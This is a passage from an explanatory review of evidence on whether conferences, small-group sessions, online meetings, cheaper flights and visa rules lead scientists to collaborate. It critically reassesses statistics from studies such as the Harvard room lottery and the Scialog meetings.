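Boudreau and colleagues write that sharing a room raised the rate for same-area pairs from 0.35% to 0.94%. The second figure seems to be a slip, because 0.94 percentage points is the size of the extra effect in their regression, and the same-room rate calculated from the counts is about 1.3%.

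They suggest three possible reasons for the pattern. Scientists may have known surprisingly little about what others in their own area were doing or wanted to do. They may have found it easier to turn a conversation into a project when they already had a lot in common. Or moving into a new clinical area may be so difficult that even a good conversation with someone from another area rarely leads to a project.

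The extra effect for same-area pairs could also be luck. It is 0.95 points when tested on its own, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 1.8. Boudreau and colleagues tested ten such differences between types of pair, and only this one was statistically significant. By the same rough calculation as for the hurricane study, ten tests have about a 40% chance of at least one false positive.

*Colocation and Scientific Collaboration* (Boudreau, Ganguli and colleagues, 2012), an earlier working paper on the same experiment, reported larger effects for pairs in similar clinical areas, pairs that included a woman, and previous co-authors. For people who had published together more than once, the estimated effect of sharing a room was 83 percentage points, but at most three such pairs shared a room, and only one of them applied together. The researchers urged caution about these results because the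 numbers were so small. In the published article, the effects for women and previous co-authors are no longer distinguishable from zero. The clinical-area result appears in both versions, so it has somewhat better support.

The competition was meant to bring imaging specialists and clinicians together, and sharing a room raised the rate for these mixed pairs by about as much as for everyone else. So even if the clinical-area result is real, it does not mean that partners should be alike in every way, since an imaging specialist and a clinician can work on the same disease with quite different skills.

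### Six years of publications

*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) followed the same scientists' publications from 2013 to 2018. It also tracked who talked to whom at the symposium, using electronic badges that participants wore. A pair counted as having talked if their badges faced each other within a metre for at least a minute. About a quarter of the badges failed, which left 306 scientists and 15,817 pairs who attended on the same night. The organisers had handed out the badges at random and nobody knew which ones worked, so the failures are unlikely to have biased the results much.

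The published figures imply that about 17% of pairs who shared a room talked to each other, compared with about 4% of pairs in different rooms. In a room of 33 people, that means each person talked to five or six of the others on average.

Because people chose whom to talk to within the room, Lane and colleagues used room assignment as an instrumental variable for talking. Sharing a room raised the chance of talking by about 13 percentage points, so they estimated the effect of talking by dividing the effect of sharing a room by 0.13. This estimate would be wrong if sharing a room also had effects that didn't depend on talking, for example if people learned about each other's work by reading posters or overhearing a discussion.

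The average effect on joint papers was about zero. Same-room pairs wrote 0.007 fewer papers together than different-room pairs, with a standard error of 0.014, so the 95% interval runs from 0.035 fewer papers to 0.021 more. Lane and colleagues say a graph of yearly rates shows an increase among same-room pairs after the symposium, but their regression does not.

This average is too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile benefit. The average pair wrote 0.031 papers together over the six years, so the interval includes both the loss of all joint papers and a gain of about two thirds. A few very productive pairs make the estimate noisy. The standard deviation is 1.0, about 30 times the mean, which implies that a joint paper picked at random would typically belong to a pair who wrote more than 30 papers together. Such pairs probably work in the same laboratory, and the estimate depends heavily on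 whether the draw put them in the same room.

The extra grant applications could have led to papers without detectably raising this average. Lane and colleagues found that pairs who had applied together and worked in the same clinical area later wrote about 3.7 more joint papers than pairs who had not applied together. That gap is not a causal effect, because many of these people might have worked together anyway, but it is a rough guide to how many papers a successful partnership produces. Sharing a room added about 0.0012 joint applications per pair. If each of those had led to four papers, the average would have risen by only 0.005 papers per pair, far less than the margin of error. Each additional pair of applicants would have had to write more than 20 papers together for the difference to be statistically significant.

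A brief meeting therefore probably starts some joint applications, but nobody has shown that it produces a lasting average gain in papers. Even the evidence on applications rests on few cases. Among the scientists with working badges, the link between sharing a room and applying together was about half as strong as in the full group and could easily be due to chance.

### The claim of 1.2 extra papers

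The abstract of *Engineering serendipity* gives a more encouraging result, that scientists who interacted wrote 1.2 more papers together when they had some overlapping interests. This estimate applies only to the 1.9% of pairs whose clinical areas partly overlapped. Another 12.6% worked in the same area, and 85.5% had no overlap. The 95% interval for the estimate, −0.2 to 2.6 papers, includes zero.

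Two people could overlap partly only if at least one of them had proposed a project that spanned two areas, such as neurology and endocrinology. About 4% of the proposals did so, or roughly 13 people out of 306. There were about 300 partly overlapping pairs, of which perhaps 80 shared a room. If they talked as often as other same-room pairs, only about 14 had a conversation. One productive partnership among so few people could change the result considerably.

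Lane and colleagues put the gain of 1.2 papers at about 7% of a scientist's publications. But the scientists published an average of 32.4 articles each over the six years, so the gain would be less than 4%.

The prediction also changed between versions. An earlier working paper with almost the same title, *Engineering Serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2019), predicted that meeting would lead to more joint papers when people worked in the same field. It used the same 15,817 pairs as the published article and reported that similarity had no direct effect on joint papers. The published article instead predicts that partly similar pairs will benefit most, and reports support for this. Because the researchers had already analysed the data once, the estimate of 1.2 papers is better treated as a hypothesis for another study to test than as a confirmed prediction.

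### Estimates that imply negative citations

Lane and colleagues estimate that talking led to 0.98 fewer joint papers among pairs in the same clinical area. They report a 95% interval of −1.7 to −0.2, which excludes zero. But the standard error in their table is 0.62, which implies an interval of −2.2 to 0.2. Because that interval includes zero, the decrease is less certain than their text suggests.

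The evidence on citations is stronger. Same-area pairs who shared a room cited each other about 0.40 fewer times over the six years than same-area pairs in different rooms, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.32. This result directly compares randomly assigned groups and does not depend on any assumption about conversations.

The estimated effect of talking is much harder to believe. For same-area pairs who did not talk, the model predicts 0.87 citations per pair. For those who did, it predicts −2.2, which is impossible. The negative number appears because the method attributes the whole difference between the rooms to the 13% or so of pairs who talked because they shared a room:

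−0.40 ÷ 0.13 ≈ −3.1 citations per pair.

A pair who would otherwise have cited each other 0.87 times can't lose 3.1 citations. One possible explanation is that sharing a room affected pairs who never talked, which would make the division wrong. The difference between the rooms may also be partly luck, which the division multiplies by about eight. Or the pairs who talked may have been likely to cite each other far more than average, in which case a large fall is possible but 0.87 is the wrong starting point. The estimated loss of 0.98 joint papers has the same problem, since the average same-area pair wrote only about 0.1 papers together. These estimates may indicate the direction of the effect, but they can't be used to measure its size.

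The abstract also states that interacting scientists from the same field cite each other "between three and seven times less". The figures behind this claim are differences of about 3 and 7 citations, not ratios. They come from the same model that predicts a negative number of citations.

### How similar partners should be

Lane and colleagues had reason to expect that partly similar people would benefit most from meeting. Two neurologists understand each other easily, but each may already know most of what the other knows. A neurologist and an oncologist have more to learn from each other, but they need enough shared knowledge to understand each other.

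The researchers expected similarity between scientists to make them cite each other less, because people in the same field compete for funding and credit. A scientist who discovers at a poster session that someone else is working on the same problem may not want to draw attention to that person's papers.

To test these ideas, Lane and colleagues measured how similar two scientists were by their clinical areas and by the number of subject keywords their earlier papers shared. The keywords came from the standard list that librarians apply to medical articles. They also measured how far each scientist's later papers used keywords that had previously appeared only in the other's work, as a sign that one had learned from the other.

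Pairs who already shared 3 to 11 keywords seemed to learn the most. Among them, talking raised the share of later keywords that had passed between the two scientists from 4.1% to 7.7%, or about six keywords per scientist, roughly as many as one article has. Among pairs who shared more than 11, the rise was only 0.2 percentage points. This fits the prediction that partial overlap is best, but the support is patchy. Keyword overlap made a difference to learning but had no clear effect on joint papers, and the reverse was true of overlap in clinical area.

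The two studies' results also seem to conflict for people in the same clinical area, who gained the most joint applications but may have lost joint papers. Lane and colleagues suggest that a close deadline favours similar partners because they need less time to understand each other and agree on a plan. Over several years, people have time to work with someone whose knowledge differs more from their own. This explanation is plausible, but the contrast could also be due to chance, because the first result depends on 20 same-area pairs who applied together and the second on a few highly productive partnerships.

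Both studies found almost no effect for pairs in different clinical areas, who make up more than 85% of the total, so some common interest probably helps. There is no good evidence that partial overlap is better than complete overlap, so these data don't justify matching people on that assumption.

### Harvard as a best case

Boudreau and colleagues call their setting a best case for finding a research partner. The scientists belonged to one university system in one city, money was available, and they could look each other up online. They argue that if 90 minutes in a room changed who applied together, finding a partner must be considerably difficult even under these conditions. Scientists scattered across many countries probably know less about each other, so a meeting could help them more.

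Lane and colleagues use the same phrase for the opposite reason. The organisers had designed the symposium to make people share ideas, and it took place at a highly selective university where research is part of the job. Participants could also apply for a grant, but not alone, and the deadline was five weeks away. At a conference without these incentives, the same conversations might lead to fewer projects.

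Distance could also stop projects from going ahead after people have met. The scientists at the symposium all worked within a cab ride of each other, and Boudreau and colleagues warned in the 2012 working paper that their results may therefore be less informative about conferences.

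## Small-group sessions and online meetings

The Scialog conferences bring together scientists from across the United States and Canada and put them in groups as small as three, whereas the smallest room at the Harvard symposium held 28 people. Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA), a nonprofit funder, started the conferences in 2010 to create new collaborations. It records who sat in which group and who then applied for money together, so researchers can study which kinds of contact lead to a team. Some of the meetings took place online during the COVID-19 pandemic, which allows a rough comparison between online and in-person meetings.

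### Assigned groups and a deadline

Each meeting has about 50 early-career scientists, whom RCSA calls fellows, and about ten senior scientists who lead discussions. It normally lasts three days. According to RCSA's *The Science of Scialog* (2022), the organisers assign the groups and give people a reason to form teams:

1. Before the meeting, fellows fill in a survey about which topics interest them and how well they know each of the other participants.
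2. An algorithm searches for groups that mix disciplines, research methods and genders. It keeps acquaintances apart in the small groups and tries to give everyone new people to meet.
3. Fellows hold 75-minute discussions in groups of about ten.
4. They then move to groups of three or four, where the organisers ask them to discuss what it would look like to work together.
5. At the end, fellows choose their own teams of two to four people and write proposals for seed funding. They typically submit 20 to 35 proposals, of which RCSA funds five to eight.

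In *Catalyzing collaborations* (released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2022), Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues studied the opening meetings of four Scialog series. The meetings had 254 participants and 4,897 pairs of fellows who could have worked together. They counted a pair as collaborating if both were on the same proposal. Three of the study's six researchers worked for RCSA.

About 4.6% of pairs of Scialog participants collaborated, compared with 0.2% at the Harvard symposium. The Scialog rate is higher partly because the meetings are small and nearly everyone joins a team with other participants, whereas most Harvard teams included only one attendee.

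### Time together

Two people in a group of ten hear less from each other in an hour than two people in a group of three. Zajdela and colleagues therefore calculated an "effective time" for each pair. They assumed that everyone speaks equally, which they admit is unrealistic. In a session of *T* minutes with *N* people, each person then speaks for *T*/*N* minutes, so any two of them spend this long listening to each other:

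effective time = 2*T*/*N*

A 75-minute discussion among ten people gives each pair 15 effective minutes. Half an hour in a group of four also gives 15, and half an hour in a group of three gives 20. A pair's total is the sum over all the sessions they shared.

Pairs who collaborated had 63% more effective time together than pairs who did not. The gap was about 7.5 minutes, which implies averages of roughly 19 and 12 minutes. It was clear at three of the meetings and weaker at the fourth, on astrophysics, where fellows already knew each other best. This could be because assigned conversations reduce the effort of finding a collaborator, and people who already know each other have less to learn from them, but one meeting is weak evidence.

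The organisers assigned fellows to groups, so friends could not seek each other out as they did at the business mixer. But the assignments were not random. Andrew Feig, a programme director at RCSA, says the organisers group people who are likely to have something they want to talk about. Fellows with a shared interest could therefore be more likely both to sit together and to collaborate, even if sitting together had no effect. The rule about separating acquaintances may bias the results the other way, because fellows who already knew each other were more likely to collaborate at two of the four meetings.

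### The schedules that organisers could have used

To separate the effect of contact from the reasons for putting people together, Zajdela and colleagues used the fact that the algorithm produces many schedules with almost the same score. The organisers choose one of them on other grounds. For one conference, the researchers compared the real schedule with the alternatives:

1. They took the 50 best alternative arrangements of the larger groups and the 50 best of the small groups. Combining them gave 50 × 50 = 2,500 counterfactual schedules.
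2. They listed the pairs who actually applied together after the real conference.
3. They calculated the average effective time that these pairs had under the real schedule.
4. They calculated the average that the same pairs would have had under each of the 2,500 alternatives.

More than 99% of the alternative schedules gave these pairs less time together than the real schedule did. If contact had no effect, about half should have given them more. The few exceptions all had the same small groups as the real schedule and differed only in the larger groups.

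A preference built into the algorithm cannot easily explain the result. Suppose Ana and Ben share an interest, and the algorithm puts them together in nearly every schedule. They get about as much time together in the alternative schedules as in the real one, so they add almost nothing to the gap. The gap comes from pairs who were together in the real schedule but apart in most alternatives.

The organisers' final choice of schedule could still explain the result. If they picked a schedule because it put some promising partners in the same small group, those people might have collaborated anyway. Choosing the schedule at random would have ruled this out. The researchers also ran the test on only one conference.

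The result is less certain than the published significance level of 0.00001 suggests. That calculation treats the 2,500 schedules as independent evidence, but they contain only about 50 arrangements of the small groups. If the organisers had been equally likely to use any of these arrangements, the real one would have ranked first by chance about one time in 50. The result is still fairly good evidence that sharing a small group affects who applies with whom.

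Among fellows who did not know each other at all, about 15% of pairs who shared a small group applied together (95% interval 10% to 21%), compared with 1.7% (0.9% to 2.8%) of pairs who did not share a group but would have under one of the alternative schedules. Sharing a small group multiplied the chance of collaborating by an estimated factor of almost nine, while sharing a room with about 30 other people at Harvard multiplied it by less than two.

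### Who works together, and how many

These figures do not mean that small groups create nine times as many teams, because much of the effect could be displacement. A rough calculation shows how much. Fellows at some of these meetings attended about four small groups of three, so each met about eight people that way. At a meeting of 50, that leaves 41 others. Applying the two rates to everyone gives

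8 × 0.15 + 41 × 0.017 ≈ 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9 partners per fellow,

which is close to the actual average of just over two. More than half of a fellow's partners would come from the eight people whom the schedule selected. With different small groups, fellows might have ended up with as many partners, but different ones. No version of the meeting went ahead without small groups, so the data can't show whether they raise the total.

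There is also no evidence that more contact produces better proposals, since neither effective time nor earlier acquaintance predicted which ones won funding. RCSA says some fellows go on to publish together whether or not they win funding, but the study did not follow them past the proposal stage.

The small groups differed from the larger ones in more than size. Feig stresses the instruction to discuss working together, which he contrasts with telling people to go and have coffee. If the instruction matters most, a small group without it might achieve much less. Comparing groups of the same size with and without the instruction would separate its effect from that of group size.

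### A model of how contact builds up

Zajdela and colleagues also proposed a model in which the chance that two people will collaborate, *P*, rises while they talk and falls while they are apart. In its simplest form, the rate of change is

d*P*/d*t* = *S*(*I*/*I*ₘₐₓ)(1 − *P*) − *WP*(1 − *I*/*I*ₘₐₓ).

Here *I* is the intensity of their contact at that moment, *I*ₘₐₓ is the greatest possible intensity, and *S* and *W* set how fast *P* rises and falls. At the greatest intensity, the second term is zero and *P* rises towards 1, while with no contact the first term is zero and *P* falls back to 0.

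This version implies that people eventually forget each other completely, so the researchers added a threshold. If two people have enough contact to push *P* past it, *P* settles at a higher level and stays there after they part. Before any adjustment for how well people already know each other, intensity within a session is 2/*N*, or 0.2 in a group of ten and 0.5 in a group of four. Thirty minutes in the group of four and 75 minutes in the group of ten therefore both give 15 effective minutes, but the shorter, more intense session could take a pair past the threshold when the longer one would not.

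The threshold model fitted the data better than seven alternatives at all four meetings. At the astrophysics meeting, it fitted only slightly better than the next-best model, which used only how well people knew each other beforehand. The researchers set the model's parameters separately for each meeting and judged the fit on the same data. The threshold is a plausible explanation for why small groups matter, but the researchers had not yet tested whether a model fitted to one meeting could predict the teams at another.

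### Groups of three

Counting pairs doesn't show whether all three members of a team ever met as a group. In *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, Zajdela and Landry compared the 52 groups of three that applied together at the same four meetings with the roughly 114,000 that did not. They estimated how much each of four kinds of contact multiplied the odds of a joint proposal. The middle two figures below are calculated from their published coefficients.

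| Contact between Ana, Ben and Chloe | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| All three shared a session | 22 |
| Each pair shared a session, but never all three | 13 |
| Two of the three pairs shared separate sessions | 7 |
| Only one pair shared a session | 2.4 |

These figures are for ten minutes of "scaled" time, meaning half an hour in a group of three or an hour and a half in a group of nine. For three people who shared no sessions, the modeled chance of applying together is about 1 in 20,000. Half an hour together as a group of three raises it to about 1 in 900.

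All four kinds of contact predicted teams, so three people do not all have to meet at once. Per minute, the difference between meeting together and meeting in separate pairs could easily be chance. But giving each pair the same contact separately takes three sessions instead of one, so an organiser who wants teams of three might save time by planning whole groups instead of only checking that each pair meets.

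Zajdela and Landry say their results are not causal evidence. They did not repeat the test with alternative schedules, so shared interests could explain part of the pattern. The significance levels are also far too strong, because the possible groups of three overlap, with each person at a 50-person meeting belonging to 1,176 of them. The total for one meeting includes all 64 participants, although only 52 were fellows. If the senior scientists rarely joined small groups or teams, counting them would make contact look more important than it was.

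### Finding partners online

When the pandemic began, RCSA moved its meetings online but kept the assigned groups. *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024), by members of the same research group, compares five online Scialog meetings with four held in person. Together, the nine meetings had 573 participants and more than 12,000 possible pairs.

Contact in assigned groups predicted which participants would form teams, more strongly online than in person. Northwestern University's *Are conferences worth the time and money?* (2022) describes an early analysis in which pairs who collaborated had 1.6 times as much contact in assigned sessions as other pairs at in-person meetings, and twice as much at online ones. These ratios show how closely teams followed the assigned groups, not how many teams formed, so they do not support the university's conclusion that online meetings were just as effective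 at starting collaborations, if not more so. Zajdela's explanation for the higher online ratio is that people online had few chances to meet over meals or during breaks, so they found their partners in the assigned sessions.

The share of participants who submitted a proposal is more informative. It was 80% online and 88% in person (RCSA, 2025). The online meetings lasted two days instead of three, which may have reduced the number of proposals, but participants then had an extra week to write, which may have increased it. The topics also differed, and online participants were tired from a day of video calls during the pandemic. With nine meetings and no random assignment, the gap of 8 percentage points could easily be unrelated to the format. The figures do show that people can form teams online when organisers assign the groups and offer money.

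People who attended in person got to know a larger fraction of the other attendees than people who attended online, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Study Reveals Why In-Person Conferences Still Matter in a Virtual World* (2025). The researchers judged online meetings about half as effective at building a community. This could matter for projects that start years later, which a count of proposals at the end of the meeting would miss. Organisers tried an online "happy hour", but RCSA describes it as a mixed success because people were reluctant to spend more time on screen.

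The researchers also studied three March Meetings of the American Physical Society, which attract about 10,000 people. Using publication records for more than 250,000 pairs of speakers, they again found that the two formats did about equally well. RCSA adds that the small Scialog meetings were much better at starting collaborations than the large physics ones, but the results are not directly comparable. Scialog participants counted as collaborating if they submitted a proposal together within days, with a grant on offer, while the physicists had to publish together. Collaboration rates per pair also fall as meetings grow.

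Researchers' own impressions of the pandemic are more negative. In a survey reported in *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers' career prospects*, 58% of 772 respondents said the pandemic had harmed their ability to find collaborators, while 20% said it had helped. They were judging the whole pandemic, including closed borders and working from home, so their answers are weak evidence about well-planned online meetings.

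### Working together online

The best experiments on video calls study how well people work together at a distance after they have found a partner. Brucks and Levav ran a laboratory experiment in which half the teams worked in person and half online. The in-person teams produced 15% to 20% more ideas, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The researchers think people on video calls narrow their visual focus to the screen, which also narrows their thinking.

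A second experiment randomly paired almost 1,500 engineers at a multinational company in five countries. Each pair suggested product ideas and chose one to submit. As in the first experiment, pairs who met in person had more ideas, and more original ones, but Scientific American reports that the quality of the idea they chose was no different.

The experimenters assigned the partners, so these results do not show whether people are better at finding partners in person. They could still matter for a small group with half an hour to think of a joint project. But if the group needs only one good idea, the second experiment gives little reason to expect a better one in person.

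Evidence from published work is broader but less reliable about causes. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu compared teams that worked in one place with teams spread across several, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and four million patents from 1976 to 2020, according to Scientific American's *Collaborating in Person May Spark More Innovative Research*. The remote teams produced fewer breakthroughs, but distance may not be the reason, because people may choose distant collaborators for different kinds of project. Like the experiments, the study looked at work within teams and did not test how teams form.

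*The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 1.6 million preprints from 2000 to 2023, each with two to 30 authors. The share of collaborations between different institutions fell from 2015 to 2021 and then rose markedly. The average distance between co-authors had been growing for years and began to grow faster around 2021. The average number of citations a preprint received in its first year declined after 2020, even when papers about COVID-19 were excluded.

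Venturini and colleagues suggest that remote work widened the choice of partners but lowered the quality of research, because people lost chance conversations. The data fit this account but are weak evidence for it. The study has no comparison group that kept meeting in person, and the fall in citations is an average over all teams, including people who work on the same corridor. Citations could have fallen for other reasons, such as changes in which fields post preprints. The distance figures are more relevant to finding partners, but they count every co-authorship, so they don't distinguish long-standing partners who moved apart from people who met online.

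There is therefore no good evidence that people must meet in person to form a team, but there is some evidence that working together only online has disadvantages. RCSA returned to in-person meetings in 2022 but kept some practices from its online ones. For example, Fellows now learn before the conference who will be in their small groups, so they can look each other up. RCSA has avoided fully hybrid meetings because it doubts that remote participants would be on an equal footing. *Catalyzing collaboration through intentional design* (Bennett and Xiao, 2026) describes a three-day hybrid meeting on biomedical computer models that had over 200 participants and produced more than ten teams. There was no comparison group, so it is hard to know how many of those teams would have formed without the meeting.

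### Dividing up the time

There is more evidence of an effect from assigned conversations than from attending the same talks. Sharing a session had no detectable effect at the political science meetings, but sharing a poster room at Harvard did have one. The Scialog results suggest that even smaller groups have a larger effect, although nobody has randomly assigned people to talks or small groups to compare the two directly.

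People in small groups meet fewer others. In an hour, each member of a group of ten gets 12 effective minutes with each of nine people, or 108 in total, while each member of a group of four gets 30 with each of three people, or 90 in total. If the chance of collaborating rose in proportion to effective time, groups of ten would produce slightly more teams. Groups of four do better only if one long exchange is more likely to lead to a collaboration than several short ones, as the threshold model implies, or if people use the time differently, for example to plan a project.

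The case for small groups is strongest where people don't know each other, have a concrete task and can soon apply for money together. All of the Scialog evidence comes from meetings like that. At a conference without a grant competition, the same groups would probably produce fewer projects, but the available studies don't show how many fewer.

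## Evidence from matched attendees, cheaper flights and visa rules

The hurricane and room lottery studies each cover one event in one field. Other researchers have looked for similar effects in chemistry, mathematics, biology, computer science and astronomy. The studies that look directly at conferences have to compare attendees with people who stayed away. Studies of cheaper or easier travel deal better with selection, but they don't measure the effect of conferences directly.

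### Cheaper flights between universities

Southwest Airlines, a large American budget carrier, opened hundreds of routes in the 1990s and 2000s. It presumably chose them for reasons unrelated to collaboration among chemists, so they serve as a natural experiment in the cost of travelling to meet. *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé, 2020) uses 413 of these routes. When Southwest arrived, average fares between the airports fell by 17% to 19% and passenger numbers rose by more than half.

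The main sample is 758 pairs of chemistry professors who worked at least 200 miles apart and wrote at least one paper together between 1993 and 2012. Southwest opened a route between each pair's home areas at some point. The study uses difference-in-differences to compare pairs whose route had just opened with pairs whose route opened at another time.

After a route opened, joint papers rose by 66% (95% interval: 31% to 110%). But the average pair wrote only 0.11 papers together a year, so the increase amounts to roughly one additional paper per pair every 15 to 20 years. Two chemists picked at random would gain far less, because they would probably never write together.

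Southwest may have favoured growing cities, where universities might have collaborated more anyway. Catalini and colleagues found no rise in joint papers in the year before a route opened, and adjusting for departments' research spending did not change the estimate. They also found no rise on routes that Southwest abandoned within two years. This last test is less convincing because Southwest probably abandoned routes where demand was poor, and those cities may not have been growing either.

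The effect also appeared surprisingly fast, with the number of joint papers already about 62% higher in the year the route opened. Chemistry journals typically took three to ten months to publish a paper after receiving it, so many of that year's papers must have been well under way before the cheap flights began. The flights may have helped people finish projects, which would fit the finding that the effect was larger for pairs who wrote together both before and after the route opened. Some of the early rise could also have another cause.

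The result holds in other fields, though its size varies. Among 431 pairs of mathematicians, joint papers rose by 28%, with an interval from 1% to 63%. Catalini and colleagues also used nearly a million papers to compare whole city regions, and found that joint papers between them rose by 17% in chemistry, 15% in physics, 27% in engineering and 64% in biology. The regional estimates allow each city to have its own growth trend, which better addresses the concern about growing cities. This is one reason to give the 17% for chemistry more weight than the 66%, although the two figures cover different people.

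### When a distant partner is worth the trouble

Catalini and colleagues explain the effect with a model in which a scientist chooses between a local and a distant partner. The payoff from working with a distant partner is

*pqe* − *αe*²/(1 + *t*) − *βt*².

Here *q* is the quality of the idea, *e* is the scientist's effort, and *p* is the chance of success, which is higher with a better-matched partner. The amount of travel, *t*, ranges from 0 to 1, and *α* and *β* determine how much effort and travel reduce the payoff. If the scientist and a distant partner never meet, the best possible payoff is (*pq*)²/4*α*, half the payoff with an equally good local partner. The distant partner is then worth choosing only if *p* is at least √2 times as high as with the local partner, or about 41% higher. Cheaper travel reduces the required advantage, and free travel would remove it.

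The model predicts that cheap flights will help most where good local partners are scarce. Joint papers rose by 137% when both chemists were more productive than their department colleagues, by 76% when one was, and by 26% when neither was. They rose by 95% for pairs from different branches of chemistry and by 40% for pairs from the same branch. Catalini and colleagues report that these gaps are statistically significant, but the standard errors for the separate groups imply that each gap would arise by chance more than 10% of the time. Among mathematicians, pairs from different branches showed no advantage.

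There is some evidence that new collaborations displaced local ones. When both chemists in a pair were more productive than their colleagues, the papers they wrote with less productive local colleagues fell by about half after the route opened. Some people therefore changed partners, as they seem to have done after the hurricane, but across all pairs, local joint papers rose by about 10%.

This is good evidence that cheaper face-to-face contact increases joint work, but only indirect evidence about conferences. A new route between Ana's city and Ben's makes it cheaper for them to visit each other, but not to attend a conference in a third city. In the model, scientists also already know who their possible partners are, whereas conferences are mainly supposed to help them find partners.

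### Visa-free entry to China

Visa requirements also make it harder to meet. Since 2023, China has allowed citizens of a growing list of countries to make short visits without a visa. *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration* compares 15 countries that joined the list between December 2023 and July 2024, most of them European, with 66 countries that had not joined. The outcome is how many preprints with authors in both China and the other country appeared each month on an archive used mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science.

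Visa-free entry raised the number of joint preprints by an estimated 14%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 25%. These percentages are approximate for countries with few joint papers, and the median was one joint paper a month. Because countries joined at different times, an ordinary regression can use early joiners as a comparison for later ones, which distorts the result if the effect grows over time. Methods designed to avoid this gave slightly larger estimates.

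Timing is a bigger problem here than in the flights study. The data end in November 2024, less than a year after the first countries joined, and the estimated effect is already significant in the first month. A visit in December is very unlikely to produce a new joint paper by January. Visits may have helped people finish existing work, but better diplomatic relations could have led to both visa-free entry and more joint research. The researchers found that publication and patent numbers did not predict which countries joined, but this does not rule out diplomacy as a common cause.

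As a check, they repeated the analysis with a biology archive and reported the same estimate and standard error as before, to three decimal places. Different data would be very unlikely to produce identical figures, so this may be a copying error, and the result needs confirming.

The finding that visa-free entry mattered less where conferences already brought people together is weak too. It is significant only at the 10% level, and the researchers measured conferences by counting joint conference papers, not by who attended. Their explanation is that conference deadlines push co-authors to work online instead of travelling. If so, the result has little to do with meeting people at conferences.

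*The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* (Tham, 2018) comes closer to measuring the effect of a meeting. It uses the timing of scientists' service as grant reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health. Pairs who served together cited each other more for up to ten years afterwards, and the increase was larger for pairs who met more often. But the study measures citations, so it does not show whether the reviewers went on to work together.

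### Invited computer scientists who stayed away

In studies of conferences, invitees who did not attend are a much better comparison group for attendees than researchers in general. The same organisers invited both groups to the same meeting, so comparing them removes any bias from the organisers' choices.

Staudt and colleagues used this comparison for the Dagstuhl Seminars. Attendees and absentees had similar numbers of papers and co-authors, and a few groups of absentees did better than the attendees. Randomly chosen computer scientists would have been a poor comparison. They averaged fewer than one paper a year, partly because many people in the publication database were no longer active.

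The remaining selection bias comes from who accepts the invitation. Attendees already had closer ties, which suggests that some came to see existing co-authors. Others may have been more interested in the topic or freer to travel. Most of these differences would make a seminar look more useful than it was, so they are unlikely to explain why Staudt and colleagues found no effect.

They also looked for an effect where it should have been easiest to see, starting with ten seminars whose guests did not already share a regular conference, assuming that these seminars were meant to launch new research areas. These guests had worked together less beforehand, but they did not visibly work together more afterwards. There was also no visible effect for people who had been publishing for five years or less.

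This result is evidence against a single seminar transforming a research community, but it is compatible with a modest effect. One of the main measures was the share of all possible pairs who published together in a given year. A seminar of 40 people has 780 pairs, so if it had the same effect as sharing a room at Harvard, about 0.12 percentage points, it would add about one collaborating pair. Staudt and colleagues could not have detected a change that small because they compared box plots of whole groups and gave no margins of error for the difference. They also failed to find about 28% of the invitees in the publication database.

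### Matched biologists at the Gordon conferences

Chai and Freeman could not get a list of people who were invited but did not attend, so they built a comparison group. They started with 1,254 people who attended 15 Gordon conferences in biology between 1992 and 1995. For each attendee, they searched a database of about nine million researchers for non-attendees whose articles over the previous five years had the same three main subject keywords. If several people qualified, they kept the two closest in experience, publications, collaborations and citations.

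Matching produced 2,016 controls, who had published about as much as the attendees and followed similar trends. But the controls had not necessarily applied to a Gordon conference, or even wanted to go, so they are a weaker comparison than Dagstuhl's absentees. Chai and Freeman tried to make up for this with instrumental variables.

Their estimates suggest that attending increased collaboration with other attendees by 9.4% for newcomers (people with no earlier co-authors at the conference) and by 19.5% for people who already had some. These percentages apply to the number of joint papers plus one, because the regression's outcome is the logarithm of that sum. A newcomer who would otherwise have written no joint papers therefore goes from 1 to 1.094, a gain of about 0.09 papers a year.

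It is also about eight times the loss of joint articles per person after the hurricane, over the same length of time. A week with about 100 specialists may well lead to more collaboration than one huge annual meeting, and biology papers tend to have many authors. But some of the difference is probably due to selection that the matching missed.

The instruments may have removed less of this selection than Chai and Freeman believe. They take the drop from 10.5-fold to 9.4% as a sign that the instruments worked, but the two figures can't be on the same scale. Newcomers averaged only 0.2 papers with other attendees after the conference, so even the full raw gap would be at most about 20% on the scale of the 9.4% estimate. The instruments may have cut the effect by half, but not by orders of magnitude.

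Two of the instruments, distance and career stage, also look invalid because they were linked to collaboration even among attendees. Attendees with ten years' experience or less formed 64% more collaborations than senior researchers, and those who lived farther away formed fewer. Chai and Freeman acknowledge that distance might affect collaboration in ways other than through attendance.

The results are also not entirely consistent. Attending appears to help both newcomers and people with existing partners, but the estimate for everyone together is a 1.8% fall, which could easily be chance. Total collaborations, including those with people outside the conference, rose by an estimated 2.1%, which could also be chance. As with the political scientists, there is more evidence that a conference changes who people work with than that it increases collaboration overall.

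Neither newcomers nor regulars clearly gained more. The estimated gain was larger for regulars, but they had more joint papers to begin with, so newcomers may have gained more in relative terms. Chai and Freeman had expected junior researchers to benefit more, but the Dagstuhl study found no similar advantage.

The Gordon and Dagstuhl results conflict less than they seem to. A gain of 0.09 papers per person would give a 40-person seminar about two more joint papers a year, which would be hard to see in a box plot.

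### A group that met for decades

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) pays for experts to meet repeatedly over many years, but mostly does not pay for their research. Buehler, Daley and Demes (2024), in *Assessing the impacts of convening experts*, studied the 93 researchers who took part in its programme on gravity and cosmology between the mid-1980s and 2022. They matched each member with one of the 26,177 people who had ever written a paper with a member, choosing someone who had first published at around the same time and had a similar number of publications and co-authors.

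By 2022, the members had formed a much denser network of co-authors than the controls. Their papers received 3.63 times the world average number of citations for their field and year, compared with 2.78 times for the controls. Buehler and colleagues conclude that long-term funding for meetings produces stronger networks and more impact.

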